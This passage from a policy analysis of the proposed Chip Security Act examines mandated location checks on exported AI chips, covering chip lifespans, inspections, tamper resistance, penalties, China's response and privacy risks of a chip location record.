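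How soon chips with the mandated feature would outnumber those without it depends on how long chips last and how fast sales grow. In 2025 Alphabet spread the cost of its servers over six years, and Amazon spread the cost of some of its servers over five. These are accounting estimates, and owners may keep working chips longer if new ones are scarce. If chips last six years, half of those in use three years after the mandate would still predate it if sales were steady, but only a ninth would if sales doubled every year. In a growing market, the feature could therefore spread much faster than the V-chip did, and chips already smuggled would become a smaller share of the total.

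A long service life also means that a chip can outlast the required reviews. If the June text, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), became law in December 2026, Commerce would have to review the mechanisms each year from 2028 to 2031. A chip exported at the end of 2027 could run until 2033, two years after the last compulsory review. Any improvement Commerce ordered would apply when a chip was exported or transferred, so a data center that kept its old chips might not have to update them. Commerce could still refuse to license new chips for a customer that had not updated its old ones.

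*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that regulators first let companies choose their own methods, then decide after a testing period whether to require a particular one. This makes sense while so little is known about how the methods perform at scale. But by the end of the testing period, companies will have built their systems around the methods they chose and will have reason to defend them. The FCC approved the television industry's own ratings in 1998 and could not replace them afterward. Under the bill, Commerce would keep the power to replace the companies' methods but would not have to use it.

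### Acting on the reports

911 phone location depended on call centers that could receive a caller's position, and the V-chip depended on broadcasters that sent ratings. A location check for chips needs landmark servers, a record of where each chip should be, and officials who investigate when a chip stops responding.

The record is hard to keep because the shell companies that import chips legally and then send them on to China disappear afterward, as the researcher Erich Grunewald told Transformer. A reporting duty placed on such an importer would disappear with it. CSET therefore wants a single body to know each chip's intended location and verify it however many times the chip changes hands. That body could be Commerce, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. CSET also wants a third party certified by Commerce to run the servers, so that chip makers do not police their own sales.

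Inspectors must then visit data centers, because a timing check cannot identify a building. CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. Suppose a million chips are supposed to report their locations, and 1,000 of them send no report for a month without explanation. Inspectors would need to make one visit if all 1,000 were in the same data center, but 300 visits if they were spread over 300 sites in 20 countries.

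CSIS doubts that Commerce's export bureau has the staff, tools or reach for such work, and argues that no device mandate can replace investigators. CSET found timing checks more cost-effective than inspections and thinks a few inspections would be enough to supplement them. These views are compatible, since the checks would save inspectors time by showing them where to look. But the June text provides no money for inspectors. Without enough inspectors, the devices could work but nobody would be able to use the results, as happened with phone location in counties whose call centers could not receive it.

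### Users who want the feature to fail

Emergency callers want rescuers to find them, and parents who set a V-chip want it to block programs. Their children may not, but a password is usually enough to keep them from overriding it. A smuggler, however, profits only if the location check fails.

The broadcast flag came closest to this situation because it restricted what the device's owner could do, but its protections only had to resist ordinary users. Protections built to that standard would not stop people who divert thousands of AI chips.

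Chips are easier to protect than films in one respect, because a smuggler who defeats the check on one chip gains only that chip, while one unprotected copy of a film can supply everyone online. A check that kept half of the smuggled chips out of China would deny users there half of the smuggled computing power.

#### Tamper resistance

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that even an imperfect check would deter large projects, since a smuggler would have to evade it on thousands of chips. The arithmetic supports this if each chip is a separate risk. If a check had a 2% chance each month of exposing any one smuggled chip, someone with 10 chips would have an 18% chance of having at least one exposed that month (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and someone with 100 chips would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

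However, the risks may not be independent. A flaw that lets someone deceive the check on one chip would probably work on every chip of the same model, which would remove the advantage of large numbers. Designers therefore need to worry most about weaknesses that many chips share, and be able to fix them quickly through firmware updates.

Secret keys stored in chips are one possible weakness, because someone holding the chip might extract them. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a 2026 paper by Tee and Happel at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes recognizing a chip by its physical characteristics instead. The method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but it would have to distinguish far more chips, over years of use, before a regulator could rely on it.

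#### Inspection

Inspectors who count chips and confirm their identities do not depend on the software that a smuggler would try to deceive, so inspections are valuable even where every chip reports normally. Commerce would therefore need to inspect some sites at random, as well as those where chips fail to report. If inspectors went only where the software flagged a problem, a smuggler who defeated the software would also avoid inspection.

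US authorities have also secretly put tracking devices into some chip shipments under investigation, according to a Reuters story in Harapan Daily, *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. This method needs no cooperation from the user, but it works because smugglers don't expect it. A mandate has to publish its requirements, so its protections must hold up against people who know about them.

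#### Penalties

Fines alone are unlikely to deter smugglers. At $36,000 each, 800 smuggled chips are worth about $29 million, while the maximum criminal fine is $1 million per violation. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction, but a shell company that has closed will not pay them. Prison is a stronger threat if American or allied courts can reach the people responsible.

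The more reliable penalty is to stop supplying anyone whose chips go missing. That works best against companies that expect to be in business next year, such as server makers, distributors and data center owners, which would then have a reason to check their own customers. It would not affect a buyer who needed only one shipment, so new companies should face the closest checks before they receive any chips. Some routes don't involve unknown companies. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and shipments across Southeast Asia. It also examined the owners of a $4.6 billion chip importer that US officials were already scrutinizing.

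#### The lawful majority

Most holders of AI chips are not smugglers, but their cooperation affects how well the check works against those who are. CSIS points out that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. A smuggler's missing chips stand out if nearly all lawful chips respond to the check, but they are hard to notice if lawful operators leave many of their own chips unresponsive.

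Lawful operators would cooperate more readily if they got something in return. The June text would have Commerce develop incentives for adopting the mechanisms and recommend where it could relax export controls for chips that have them. CSIS prefers voluntary verification to a mandate, and would give customers who take part easier access to American technology. A voluntary program could suit established companies, but smugglers would not join, so it would help enforcement only if Commerce treated buyers who stayed out as higher risks.

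### China's reaction

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. According to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the agency said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had "location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". Nvidia denied it. The Chip Security Act had been introduced two months earlier and was far from becoming law, but the idea of tracking had already given Chinese regulators a reason to question a chip that the United States had just allowed Nvidia to sell in China.

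Despite its suspicion, Beijing let three of China's largest technology companies buy H200 chips in January 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Chinese companies need computing power while domestic chip makers catch up, and officials seem willing to permit purchases when the need is great enough. Their complaints about backdoors may therefore be motivated as much by a desire to promote Chinese chips as by concern about security.

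Given this mixed response, a location check alone is unlikely to end Chinese demand for American chips. The larger risk to the mandate is that foreign governments interfere with the check itself. China could forbid data centers on its territory from responding to American servers, even for chips it had bought legally. Other countries might restrict what data may leave their territory. The June text requires Commerce to explain how its rules would work under such laws and to be flexible where they conflict. Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* warns that other regions could impose monitoring requirements in response. A chip maker might then face several governments, each requiring reports that another prohibits.

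### Wider uses of a location check

Carriers built phone location systems for emergencies and other services, and later sold customers' locations. A chip location check could also expand beyond its original purpose, though its basic data reveals much less than a phone's location does. The check measures a response time, which shows roughly where a chip is but not who is using it or for what.

A location check can't show who is using a chip. As CSIS notes, a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor, and its location would be the same. If remote rental replaced smuggling, a working location check would catch few of the people Congress was worried about, and officials would have an argument for checking what the chips were doing.

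The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that the original bill's study of additional mechanisms could lead to workload checks, reduced performance or a kill switch. Later drafts dropped workload checks from the study. They neither direct Commerce to require a kill switch nor forbid one.

Rehman wants the Commerce Department to be required to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, partly because it could help verify a future treaty limiting the training of powerful AI models. Governments in such a treaty would need to know where large numbers of chips were, and the record would give them a place to start. It would leave out chips that stay in the United States.

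The June text would apply the confidentiality rule of the 2018 export law and require Commerce to prioritize reducing privacy and security risks when it designs improved mechanisms. But it does not limit the use of the location record to smuggling investigations, set a date for deleting old entries or specify which other agencies may use it. Even the 911 Act's consent requirement did not stop carriers from selling location data.

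Firmware updates let a chip maker repair a weakness in a location check after sale without replacing the chip, but they could also add a report on workloads or a command to slow the chip down. Foreign buyers would therefore have to trust future American governments as well as the present one. Congress could reassure them by prohibiting such additions without a new law, instead of saying only that the bill does not direct them. It could also require independent experts to inspect each update, so that customers could confirm that the check still did nothing but verify location.
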